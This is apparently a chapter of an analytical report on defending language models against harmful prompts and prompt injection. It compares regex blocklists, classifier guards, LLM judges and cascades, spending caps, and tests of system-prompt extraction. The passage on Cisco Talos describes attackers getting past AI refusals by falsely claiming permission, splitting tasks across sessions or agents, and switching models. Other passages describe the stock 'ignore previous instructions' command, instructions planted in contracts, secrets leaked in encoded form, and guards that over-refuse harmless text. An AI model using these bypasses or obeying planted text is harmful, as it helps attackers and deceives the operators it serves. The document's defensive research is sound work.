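The blocklist flagged none of ten harmless prompts, but ten prompts are too few to show that its false positive rate is low. A filter that wrongly flags 5% of harmless prompts has a 60% chance of flagging none in a sample of ten. Munirathinam's detector, described in the first section, looked better on a small sample than on a larger one.

A reminder in the system prompt reduced successful attacks more than the blocklist did, from 10 to 2 with Mistral-7B and from 9 to 1 with Llama-3.1-8B. The reminder was to refuse harmful requests however the user framed them, so it didn't depend on particular phrases. But Niloy and Rahaman didn't measure how many harmless requests the reminder made the models refuse.

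They did test hypothetical framing, a common form of indirect request, but only without the blocklist. Across seven models, 53.4% of requests framed as hypothetical or fictional received a reply with at least some harmful content, compared with 7.7% of direct requests. A language model classified the replies, and people haven't yet properly checked its labels. It labelled most of the harmful replies as only partly harmful. Even so, the gap suggests that a test of phrase filters should include hypothetical requests, which the nine patterns haven't yet been tested on.

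### What a longer list can't do

Crawford and McClure (2026), in *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks*, argue that a finite set of regexes, however large, can't cover all imitations of the markers that separate turns in a chat, because a language model may recognise formats that nobody has listed.

A finite set of rules can cover endless variation, but it is hard to cover the harmful variants without also blocking harmless text. The regex `.*` matches any line of text, so it would block every possible marker along with everything else. A rule against any word in square brackets would catch many imitation markers, but also editorial notes and a good deal of computer code.

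Even a filter that judges meaning has mathematical limits. Two people could agree in private that certain remarks about meetings are instructions to move stolen money, and choose those remarks so that their messages contain the same sentences in the same proportions as ordinary office mail. Any filter that reads only the text must then flag the same share of coded and honest messages. If its false positive rate is 1%, its recall on the coded messages is also 1%.

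The result also covers less perfect imitation. For any set of texts, compare the chance that a harmful message belongs to it with the chance that a harmless one does, and let d be the largest difference for any set. The messages that a filter flags form one such set, so

recall ≤ false positive rate + d

If d is 0.1, no filter with a 1% false positive rate can catch more than 11% of the harmful messages. The bound barely limits the filter when d is close to 1.

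For the charity, d is probably large. Scammers who target it have to write something that a stranger will understand and act on, so their emails can't look exactly like those of a regular supplier. The limit also applies only to the text. An operator who considers the sender's address or past behaviour may be able to separate messages whose wording is identical.

When text contains a computer program, a filter also cannot always tell whether running the program would display a scam message. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run for ever. If a filter could always detect the scam, someone could take any program, suppress its normal output, and add an instruction at the end that displays the scam. The altered program would display it if and only if the original finished, so the filter could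 be used to decide whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

The proof assumes that programs may run for an unlimited time and that the filter must be right in every case. Real filters can avoid the problem by accepting some errors. For example, an operator can run a program for ten seconds on an isolated computer and block it if the result is still unclear. This rule is workable, though it will block some harmless programs.

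A filter that does much less computation than the model it protects has a further weakness. In principle, a writer can encode a request so that decoding it takes more computation than the filter has time for, but less than the model can do. This works only if no shortcut exists for decoding the text, which cryptographers usually have to assume because they can't prove it, and if the model can carry out a long calculation without mistakes. The operator can respond by refusing text that the filter can't decode, but this would also block some unusual but honest requests.

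These arguments rule out a filter that catches every possible harmful message without also blocking harmless ones, but they don't show how often people send messages of the difficult kind. An imperfect filter can still be useful, as Munirathinam's regexes were in catching most of the openly worded attacks. How useful it is depends largely on how many attackers write plainly.

### Attackers who needed no disguise

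Some evidence comes from *Keep going bro you've got this*, an August 2026 analysis by Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco. The researchers collected records of what hackers and other users had typed into AI coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The hackers had accidentally exposed these records online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

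Cisco Talos found that users usually just claimed to have permission. They said that they owned the equipment, or that the work was part of a security competition or a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies pay people to report flaws. Some saved these claims in the tool's long-term memory to avoid repeating them. Others split a task across several sessions so that no single request revealed the task's purpose. Talos found no sophisticated encoding in the requests.

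The operators of one automated hacking system wrote their instructions with neutral verbs instead of openly offensive ones. They also divided the work among more than a dozen AI agents, none of which received the whole plan. Cisco Talos found little or no sign that the models resisted. Because the operators used both techniques together, it is unclear from the records how much each contributed to the lack of resistance.

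Better word recognition wouldn't solve the problem in another case. A man running a bulk-mail operation asked a model about emails that told people their accounts were being updated. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and compared the emails to phishing. When he claimed that the recipients were former users of his website, the model accepted this without evidence and withdrew its objection. It had interpreted the request correctly but had no way to check his claim.

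Models refused in some cases and asked for written proof of authorisation in others. One user argued with a model for a long time, then switched to another without those restrictions. A different model objected to a tool for overloading websites only after it had written a working version.

These records can't show how common disguise is among attackers in general, because they come from people careless enough to leave them exposed. More careful attackers may work differently. Some of the users may also have been honest security researchers, as Cisco Talos acknowledges. The obstacle in these conversations was usually the model's own refusal rather than a list of words, so users who could get past it by saying "I'm allowed to do this" had no reason to learn a cipher.

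The Roblox players in the previous section had a reason to change their wording, because they could see the filter mask it. Comparing the two groups suggests that people disguise a message about as much as they need to in order to get it through. If so, people will change their messages in response to a new phrase filter, and a developer can't estimate the filter's recall from messages written before it existed. People are likely to try the easiest changes first, so a developer should test a filter against plain rewording and false claims of permission before spending much effort on elaborate codes.

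## Classifiers in place of lists

A classifier guard, which scores text instead of matching it against a list, can catch "Money for your project" even if its developer never thought of those words. It can also flag an ordinary contract that contains no suspicious phrase.

### From text to a decision

As in the spam classifiers described earlier, a tokeniser first turns "Money for your project" into numbered tokens, probably one for each word. The model then turns each token into a long list of numbers and recalculates the lists several times, mixing in information from the surrounding tokens. By the end, "project" has different numbers in an email about a grant than in one about a school play. Finally, the model multiplies these numbers by weights it learned in training and adds them up to a single number z, which it converts to a score between 0 and 1:

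score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If z is 2, the score is 0.88, and if z is −3, it is 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, a common choice, the program blocks an email that scores 0.88. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would let that email through but also reduce false alarms, so the guard's recall and false positive rate both depend on the threshold.

Many guards accept only about 512 tokens at a time, so the program splits a long document into pieces and usually flags the whole document if any piece scores above the threshold. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, it will flag about 12% of harmless documents with 13 pieces (1 − 0.99^13).

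A classifier can recognise new wording because it has usually been trained first on a great deal of ordinary text. It learns from that text to give similar numbers to words that people use in similar ways, such as "funding", "grant" and "money". When the developer then trains it on labelled scams about funding, some of what it learns also applies to scams about grants.

### Learning the phrase instead of the purpose

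Training rewards the model for giving the right label, whatever clue it uses. If 95 of 100 scams in the training data contain "reply today" and almost no honest emails do, a model that relies on that phrase alone will label nearly all of the emails correctly. It will have learned a rule much like the charity's, but in a form nobody can read.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, describe this as a surface feature carrying more information about the label than the writer's intent does. That can't be literally true if people labeled the examples by intent, but a model can learn to recognize a phrase much more easily than the writer's intent.

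The researchers tested the idea using only harmless text. One experiment put two exam questions in the same prompt. A version of the language model Llama 3 trained to resist prompt injection refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Without that training, Llama 3 refused 0.5% and 4%. The trained version probably refused the second question more often because attacks in its training data tended to come late in the prompt. In another experiment, adding a single word that is common in attacks, such as "override", raised false refusals by up to 50%. The exam experiment tested language models trained to defend themselves rather than separate guards, but both learn from similar labelled examples.

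Separate guards differ in how strongly they react to words typical of attacks. *NotInject* is a public set of harmless prompts that contain one, two or three such words. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guard Granite wrongly flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three, while ShieldGemma flagged none of the prompts. Developers can add harmless examples with these words to the training data, but *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found that this mainly removes false alarms on prompts that resemble the added examples.

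A guard can also learn a bad shortcut while its overall results improve. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) followed Meta's Prompt Guard 2 through three rounds of extra training. Its F1 score over all the test data rose from 0.934 after the first round to 0.941 after the third. The guard raised no false alarms on harmless Wikipedia text after the first round but did after later rounds, so a developer who chose the version with the best overall score would also get these false alarms.

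### High scores on familiar material

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen guards on three public tests of prompt injection to check how well results on one test predict results on another. BIPIA hides instructions in emails, tables and answers about code. AgentDojo hides them in the data that a simulated office assistant retrieves. For τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, Liu added them to product names. The table shows the recall of four guards, each with its threshold set so that it flagged 1% of the harmless texts in the same test.

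| Guard | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Horizon Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

PIGuard's training data explains its result on BIPIA. The data included 1,116 texts from BIPIA, with most of the attacks from the half meant for training. Liu tested only on the other half, but its attacks appeared in the same kinds of emails and tables. PIGuard had also trained on 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, though only as short prompts. This training didn't help it detect the instructions within unfamiliar text. It caught 52.1% of the texts containing those 53 instructions and 55.8% of the texts containing the nine that weren't in its training data.

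Horizon Labs' guard is the best evidence that classifiers can catch wording absent from their training data. Liu searched five public datasets used to train it and found none of the attacks from the three tests, yet the guard had the highest recall on both AgentDojo and τ-bench. Its training data did include instructions planted in documents and in data from software tools, where the attacks in those two tests also appear. Liu's search could only find exact copies, so the training data may have included paraphrases of the attacks.

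False alarms were more consistent. A guard that often flagged harmless data in AgentDojo usually did so in τ-bench too, but how often it flagged ordinary web pages and emails didn't predict its false alarms on these benchmarks. PIGuard gave the highest possible score to a message confirming that a password had been updated. At its default threshold, it flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless texts, which would have interrupted 59.8% of the tasks because most tasks involve several texts.

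### Eleven guards read contracts

Contracts are difficult for guards to screen because they are long and full of legitimate instructions. They are also a plausible place for an attack. If a company asks a language model whether a supplier's contract promises a certain level of service, the supplier could have drafted the contract to include a sentence telling automated readers to answer no.

Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), who all work for the contract-review company Ivo AI, tested eleven guards on this problem in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*. They used 683 private contracts from a contract-review service and 510 public ones from CUAD, a research collection. They first ran the guards on the unaltered contracts to count false alarms, then planted instructions in 60 of the private contracts and 60 of the public ones.

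Nine of the planted texts told an automated reader to give a false answer, leave something out or rely only on a particular clause. Some used the blunt style of chatbot attacks and others the language of contracts. Before running anything on the contracts, Heimann and colleagues wrote five regexes for comparison, based on published attack phrases. These match commands to ignore, disregard, forget, override or not follow earlier instructions.

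The table gives the share of harmless contracts that each guard flagged at its default threshold of 0.5. The recall columns instead use a threshold chosen to give a false positive rate of 1%. The regexes have no threshold to adjust.

| Detector | False positives, private | False positives, public | Recall, private | Recall, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five regexes | 0.29% | 0.00% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
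| Prompt Guard 2 (smaller version) | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.59% | 2.35% | 0.7% | 3.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 1.02% | 0.20% | 21.3% | 23.9% |
| Wolf Defender | 4.98% | 4.12% | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| PIGuard | 8.64% | 11.96% | 4.6% | 31.3% |
| Horizon Labs | 15.37% | 11.76% | 38.0% | 31.5% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 17.42% | 6.08% | 2.8% | 23.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.61% | 42.55% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
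| TestSavant | 78.62% | 78.04% | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| deepset | 91.36% | 100.00% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| DistilBERT | 92.39% | 100.00% | 0.0% | 3.0% |

No guard beat the regexes on every measure. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 had no false alarms because it flagged almost nothing, with or without planted instructions. Two guards flagged every public contract. ProtectAI's second version flagged about a hundred times as many private contracts as its first, so a newer version isn't necessarily better.

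The regexes' recall of 22.2% is less impressive than it looks, because it is two texts out of nine, and two of the planted texts contained the stock command to ignore all previous instructions. A supplier who left out that phrase would have reduced the regexes' recall to zero. Horizon Labs' guard also caught more than the regexes in both collections, though an operator would have to accept false alarms on 1% of contracts. The comparison shows that most of these guards do poorly on contracts, where they add little to five lines of pattern matching.

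In a second measurement, Heimann and colleagues compared the scores each guard gave an altered contract and its original. A guard that scored them at random would give the altered version the higher score half the time, for a result of 0.5. Horizon Labs' guard did best, with 0.898 on the private contracts and 0.888 on the public ones. But it also reached 0.833 and 0.729 when the added text was harmless, such as an ordinary clause about sending notices, so it is partly detecting that a paragraph was inserted rather than the attack itself. ProtectAI v2's result on the private contracts was 0.369, which means that planted instructions usually lowered the score it gave a contract.

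### The same instruction in different words

To find out what the guards were reacting to, Heimann and colleagues wrote 504 sentences that varied one feature at a time. The sentences covered every combination of six instructions, two ways of addressing the reader, two verbs ("must" and "shall"), three openings and seven contract topics. Five of the instructions were harmful, and the harmless one asked the reader to include the contract's effective date in every summary. The sentences opened with the stock command, with the lawyers' phrase "Notwithstanding any other provision hereof", or with neither.

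The table shows results for four guards and two of Anthropic's language models, which the next part describes. The last column is the share of harmful instructions flagged minus the share of harmless instructions flagged.

| Detector | Average score, no opening | Change with the stock command | Harmful minus harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.04 | +0.90 | −0.5 points |
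| PIGuard | 0.25 | +0.75 | +3.8 points |
| Horizon Labs | 0.46 | +0.53 | −4.3 points |
| Wolf Defender | 0.37 | +0.63 | +27.9 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.86 | +0.11 | +94.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.91 | +0.07 | +97.9 points |

One familiar phrase changed Prompt Guard 2's rating of a sentence from almost certainly harmless to almost certainly an attack. What the sentence asked for made practically no difference, so on these sentences the classifier behaved like a regex for that phrase. ProtectAI v2 reacted nearly as strongly to the lawyers' phrase, which appears in many honest contracts and probably contributed to its false alarms.

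Seven of the eleven guards gave lower scores to instructions that named an AI system as the reader. A lawyer would probably find such an instruction more suspicious. Some of the drops were tiny, but Wolf Defender's score fell by an average of 0.26.

Even when a guard recognised an instruction on its own, it could miss the same instruction in a long text. ProtectAI v1 flagged three of the four texts in chatbot style when it received them individually. When those three texts were placed inside contracts, it flagged only 2% of the contracts, apparently because the surrounding clauses obscured them. A regex doesn't have this weakness, because it matches its phrase however long the surrounding text is.

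### Asking a language model

A developer can also give the text to a general language model and ask whether it contains an attack. Heimann and colleagues did this with Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. They asked each model about an instruction's target and effect. Opus gave every altered contract a higher score than its original and had no false positives. Haiku scored 0.982 and 0.969 on the same comparison, with false positive rates of 1.67% on the private contracts and 5.00% on the public ones.

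These false positive rates come from fewer contracts than the guards' rates. A rate of 5.00% can't come from the 510 public contracts, because it would be 25.5 of them, but it is exactly 3 of 60. So Heimann and colleagues seem to have tested the language models only on the contracts in which they planted instructions, 60 from each collection. Opus raised no false alarms on 60 contracts, but its true rate could still be almost 5%.

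The language models also caught some attacks that contained no instructions, which the guards missed almost completely. The three planted texts of this type only made claims, for instance that lawyers for both sides had already settled the question. Such claims contain nothing that a guard trained on commands would recognize.

Haiku's main weakness was the harmless request to mention the effective date, which it flagged in 80% of cases. To fix this, Heimann and colleagues built a cascade, in which Haiku checks every contract and Opus checks only those that Haiku flags. If the small model costs c₁ per contract, the large one costs c₂ and the small one flags a share f, the average cost is

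c₁ + f × c₂

Suppose the first model costs 1 cent per contract, the second costs 10 cents, and the first flags 5% of contracts for the second to check. The cascade then costs 1.5 cents per contract instead of 10. The real cascade cost 6.5 times less than using Opus for every contract, and only 0.02 cents per contract more than Haiku alone. It caught 90% of the planted instructions, had no false alarms on the unaltered contracts and no longer flagged the harmless request. But a cascade can't catch anything its first model misses, and its cost rises with the number of suspicious documents. The price comparison covers only contracts without attacks, and Heimann and colleagues didn't measure how long the checks took.

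Ivo AI has an interest in showing that language models can review contracts safely. Its staff wrote both the planted instructions and the prompt that detects them, and outsiders can't inspect the private contracts. However, the staff published their planted texts and prompts, and the guards did just as badly on the public collection. The staff also had an OpenAI model write more attacks without seeing the originals. Most guards performed about the same on these, but PIGuard and ProtectAI v1 did much worse, probably because they had recognised particular phrases in the original set.

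Liu's results suggest that not every language model works well as a classifier. He gave the user's request and the retrieved text to two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and asked whether the text was trying to make the assistant do something else. They caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks in AgentDojo and τ-bench, fewer than the best specialised guards. The wording of the question may matter as much as the size of the model. Liu's prompt asked about actions, and Qwen caught only 1% of the BIPIA attacks that tried to change how the assistant answered the user's question.

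Both studies fixed all their attacks in advance, and neither tried revising a planted instruction after the language models had caught it. A language model that screens a contract has to process the supplier's text, so the supplier can write instructions for the detector as well as for the model that does the review. The near-perfect scores for Opus are therefore weak evidence of how well it would catch a supplier who has access to the same detector and time to experiment.

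### Static tests and adaptive attackers

A static test uses attacks that somebody collected without trying them on the defence. An adaptive attacker tries an attack, observes the result and revises the attack. Even an attacker who knows very little about the rules, a situation discussed in the section on secrecy, benefits from being able to try again.

If a guard catches 95% of attacks in a static test, and each new version of an attack has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 50 versions passes is 1 − 0.95^50 = 92%. A real attacker can do better by learning from each failure, or worse if all the versions share the feature that the guard recognises. The guard's measured recall on single messages can therefore be accurate but give the operator almost no information about how well the guard will stop an attacker who keeps trying.

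*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, and adaptive attacks broke all of them. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most had reported rates near zero. Four of the 12 were guards that filter text. Attacks got past three of these guards in more than 90% of attempts and past the fourth, PIGuard, in 71%.

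These percentages are for an attacker with a lot of computing power who learns the guard's score after every attempt. The limits on testing described earlier may help the same guard last longer, but they don't make it better at recognising attacks. In a competition with more than 500 participants, human attackers also got past every defence they tried, some of them with only limited feedback. Nasr and colleagues still consider guards useful against unsophisticated attackers, who make up an unknown share of all attackers.

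He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of test on AgentDojo in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. The table shows the highest success rate any attack reached against Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with each defence. MELON runs the assistant a second time without the user's request to check whether it still takes the same actions, and MetaSecAlign trains the language model to ignore planted instructions.

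| Defence | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0%* |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% |

\* The detailed results also list this as the highest of six attacks.

The static rates come from all 420 test cases, while the adaptive rates come from 40 that He and colleagues chose because the undefended model had already failed on them. Some of the increase therefore comes from using harder cases.

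A rough estimate suggests that this doesn't explain all of it. Under the static attack that worked best against PIGuard, the undefended model failed in 25.7% of the 420 cases and the model with PIGuard failed in 5.7%, or about 22% as many. If the undefended model had failed in all 40 selected cases and PIGuard's misses were spread evenly, the model with PIGuard would have failed in about 9. The best adaptive attack succeeded in 20. Running the static attacks on the same 40 cases would have answered the question.

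He and colleagues also propose a defence that trains the model to check whether each action follows from the user's request. In their own tests, no adaptive attack succeeded against it in more than 7.5% of the selected cases, but several of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well in their developers' tests.

### Training on generated variants

One remedy for a guard that learns the phrases in its training data is to train it on the same request in many different forms. Anthropic did this to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language describing what is forbidden and allowed. For chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed ones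 include explaining high-school chemistry.

A language model then wrote questions and answers for each category. These were translated, paraphrased and altered with known jailbreak techniques, so the training data contained many versions with the same meaning. A language model also invented new attacks. The allowed categories went through the same process. Otherwise, the classifier might learn to flag every translation as an attack. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new data.

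Sharma and colleagues trained one classifier to check the user's message and another to check the model's answer. The second classifier updates its score after every token and stops the answer as soon as the score exceeds a threshold, so the user can read the answer while the model is still writing it.

Anthropic first tested a prototype with human attackers, who could adapt. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had found a method that produced at least half the detail of an unprotected model on all ten. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a commercial product.

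An improved version was practical to use. It blocked more than 95% of a set of attacks that used techniques absent from its training data, while the same model without classifiers blocked 14%. It refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary conversations and used 23.7% more computation. But these attacks were fixed in advance. The 3,000 hours of human testing were done on the earlier version, so the results of that testing and the low refusal rate can't be attributed to the same system.

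### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses two weaknesses found in further testing. Attackers could scatter a request across harmless-looking text, or have the model answer in a code that a classifier couldn't decode without seeing the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate checks with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

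This increased computation by half, so they added a cascade like the one for contracts. The first stage of the final version is a linear probe, which multiplies numbers inside the language model by learned weights and adds them up. The language model has already calculated these numbers to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

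The table compares the four designs. It shows how much compute each uses relative to Anthropic's earlier system. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
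| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one-fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier needs, and it refuses roughly 0.05% of requests. Cunningham and colleagues compare this refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so much of the improvement came before the final system.

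The gain in robustness is less certain because it depends on very few events. Testers found one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 attempts, over an estimated 1,736 hours. At the older system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but they would still have had a 12% chance of finding one or none if attempts were independent. The testers' skills and rewards also differed between rounds.

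Nobody in Anthropic's bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two classifiers, but experts outside it found some with considerable effort and automated tools. The final system passed a similar programme. It is harder to break than an unguarded model, but a more determined team might still find a universal jailbreak.

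## Where exact rules hold

Suppose the charity lets an AI agent pay its bills, and a scammer sends an email that tells the agent to transfer money. The administrator could filter incoming email for phrases typical of such instructions, or limit the agent's payments to £500 a day. Both rules are exact, but a scammer who learns the filtered phrases can reword the instruction and still get the full amount. The payment limit would cap the loss at £500 a day even if the scammer knew about it.

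A payment limit restricts the harm itself, so an attacker who stays under it takes less money. This is why paraphrasing made no difference to the budget controls that Maiorano tested. A filter that matches wording checks only for a sign of harm, which an attacker can usually change without giving up anything. For example, a supplier who reads the five regexes for contracts can avoid their phrases and still plant the same instruction.

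| Rule | What an attacker who knows it can still do |
|---|---|
| Blocklist of phrases | Express the same request in unlisted words |
| Spending cap | Take any amount up to the cap |
| Rate limit | Make each attempt count, or use more accounts |
| Allowlist of actions | Misuse an action on the list |
| Strict output format | Supply false values in the right format |

### Caps, counters and formats

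A cap has to limit the right quantity. If the charity limits each payment to £500, a scammer can still get £5,000 through ten payments. A daily limit of £500 prevents this from happening in one day, but still allows a loss of £15,000 over 30 days if nobody checks the accounts. The charity can at least calculate that maximum loss in advance, which it can't do with a list of phrases. However, either limit also stops the agent from paying an honest bill for £600.

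A rate limit helps most when the harm grows with each message, as with spam, and less when a single success can do the harm. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) found that about 100 queries were usually enough to recover most of a chatbot's hidden instructions. A limit of 20 messages a day would spread those queries over five days.

Operators can also count suspicious messages instead of all messages. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) studied an online game in which players try to make a language model reveal a password. They calculated that ending a session after three flagged attempts would have stopped 75% of the attacks that had passed every separate check. Players had often set off the checks several times before they found a message that passed. The rule also ends the sessions of honest users whose requests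 look suspicious, and outside the experiment an attacker might start a new session. The researchers work for Lakera, which sells protection for AI systems.

A strict output format limits what one part of a system can pass to another. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopping agent built from two language models. The first reads customer reviews, which may contain planted instructions, but can't buy anything. It returns two whole numbers for each review, rating how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. The second model chooses what to buy and receives these numbers but never the text of the reviews.

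A score from 0 to 10 has 11 possible values, so it carries at most log2(11), or about 3.5 bits of information. That is less than a computer normally uses to store one letter, and too little to hold an instruction to buy something else. The range has to be limited because a whole number of unlimited size could encode an entire message. Jacob and colleagues also limit how many values the first model may return, so that an attacker can't spread a message across a long list.

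No planted instruction succeeded against this agent or two others Jacob and colleagues built in the same way. But a dishonest review can still earn a 10, and they explicitly exclude misleading values from their guarantee. The second model also loses useful details, such as a reviewer's warning that the food arrived spoiled.

### Nine set-ups and a persistent attacker

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) report that the only single defence that held was a filter that searches a model's answers for secret text. This is surprising because such a filter is a blocklist, which should fail against someone who knows about it. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that tests AI systems.

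One paper tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a system prompt containing a persona name, five ordinary instructions and three secrets, including a database access ID. Another copy of Gemini ran the attack, sending ten messages per round. After each round, it rewrote the five highest-scoring messages, used patterns it had found in the answers, and tried strategies it had rarely or never used. According to the paper, the tests included more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups.

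A program scored each answer. It added 0.30 for each secret, 0.10 for the persona name, and 0.05 for each run of at least seven words from the system prompt. Any score above zero counted as a leak. The table shows when each set-up first reached a score of 0.9, which takes all three secrets or another combination that adds up to the same score.

| Set-up | Round in which the score reached 0.9 |
|---|---|
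| No defence | 9 or earlier |
| Regexes and a classifier on the user's message | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Tags marking the user's message as data | 84 |
| Priority levels for instructions | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | Not in 500 rounds |
| All defences combined | Not in 500 rounds |
| All defences except the output filter | Not in 5,000 attacks |

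The first defence to break screened users' messages with regexes for common attack phrases, then with Gemini for attacks the regexes missed. By round 39, the attacker had sent at most 390 messages, and needed only one to pass both checks and persuade the model to answer. Deep and colleagues seem to have run most of these long tests only once, so the ten-round gap between this defence breaking and the next may be due to chance.

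The difference between short and long tests is more convincing. With security rules at both ends of the prompt, the worst answer in the first 25 rounds scored 0.05, which corresponds to a single phrase. By round 277, the attacker had obtained an answer that scored 0.95. A developer who stopped after 25 rounds would have thought this defence was nearly perfect.

Deep and colleagues then tested the output filter in six more runs of 500 rounds, three with the filter alone and three with all the other defences added. They recorded no leaks. The paper gives the total as 15,000 attacks, but six runs of 5,000 attacks make 30,000, so 15,000 may be the number for each set-up.

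### The filter and the score share a blind spot

The output filter blocks answers that contain a piece of the system prompt. The scoring program searches answers for the secrets, the persona name and phrases, which all come from the system prompt. The filter should therefore already have blocked any answer that would have scored above zero.

If the secret is MAPLE47 and the model returns it backwards, as 74ELPAM, the filter finds no match and delivers the answer. The scoring program also finds no match and records no leak, although anyone who reads the answer can work out the secret. The result of zero leaks shows that the filter reliably blocks the strings it looks for, but it doesn't show how often the secrets got out in another form. Running more attacks and scoring them the same way wouldn't show that either.

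The scoring probably weakened the attack as well. An answer containing a reversed secret scored zero, the same as a refusal, so the program could not favour the message that produced it. Every score was zero, so the program's choice of the five "best" messages was arbitrary. The attacking model could still learn from the text of the answers, but it no longer had the differences in score that led to the breakthroughs against other defences.

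Deep and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Under future work, they write that both the filter and the scoring miss paraphrased secrets and that encoded answers can evade them. They suggest adding a check based on meaning. But the abstract and conclusion report zero leaks without this qualification, and the paper doesn't discuss how the scoring affected the attacker's ability to adapt.

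Zhang and colleagues had already tested output filtering against adaptive attacks, although the paper claims that nobody had. Their filter blocked any answer sharing five consecutive words with the system prompt, and it stopped every extraction until they asked for the text in an altered form. They then recovered between 68% and 80% of the prompts from Llama-2-chat-70B, the largest of three models, but almost none from the smallest, which couldn't follow the instructions for altering its output. Such a filter may therefore get weaker when the operator upgrades the model behind it. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026) describes the same weakness in models' own refusals, where a model that refuses to reveal its system prompt may still do so when asked for a different output format.

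Other tests avoid the blind spot by checking what the attacker learned. In the password game, players advance only by entering the correct password, so an altered copy counts if the player can decode it. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest with 44 defences that used the same principle. Attackers broke every defence at least once, including those of the three prize-winning teams, whose filters also looked for common alterations of the secret. The models in that contest were older than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Deep and colleagues could have scored their test this way by asking the attacker to state the secrets.

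*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) also scores answers by how similar their meaning is to the system prompt. With its proposed defence, almost no answers matched the prompt exactly (0.00 to 0.01), while similarity of meaning ranged from 0.02 to 0.25. The higher figures don't prove that more leaked, because the scales differ and two texts can be somewhat similar by chance. They do give a reader some warning of leaks that an exact match would miss.

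The value of the output filter is also in doubt. With every other defence in place but no output filter, the highest score in 5,000 attacks was 0.10. A single secret is worth 0.30, so the scoring program found no complete secret even without the filter. The filter's measurable benefit in that comparison was to stop 23 answers containing the persona name or fragments of the instructions. The paper doesn't report how many harmless answers the filter blocked, and preventing a bot from stating its own name would annoy some users.

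Swept AI has a commercial interest in persuading readers that most defences fail and that short tests are misleading. The abstract recommends that only trusted staff use AI systems for sensitive work until "tools like Swept AI" have verified the defences. Both claims are consistent with the work of Nasr and colleagues on adaptive attackers, so the commercial interest alone isn't a good reason to reject them. The problem with the output-filter result comes from the test method, whoever runs the test.

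### Who chooses the form

Deep and colleagues argue that an output filter works because it has to recognise only a finite set of secrets, while attackers can phrase their requests in endless ways. But each of the three secrets can also be written in endless ways. If an attacker can ask the model to rewrite a secret, the filter can miss it in the answer, just as a phrase list can miss a reworded request.

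Exact matching is still useful when nobody is trying to disguise the text. A model that quotes a password by mistake will probably quote it as written, as will a program that copies an access key into a log file. A filter for the exact string catches these accidents with little computation and, if the string is long and random, hardly any false alarms.

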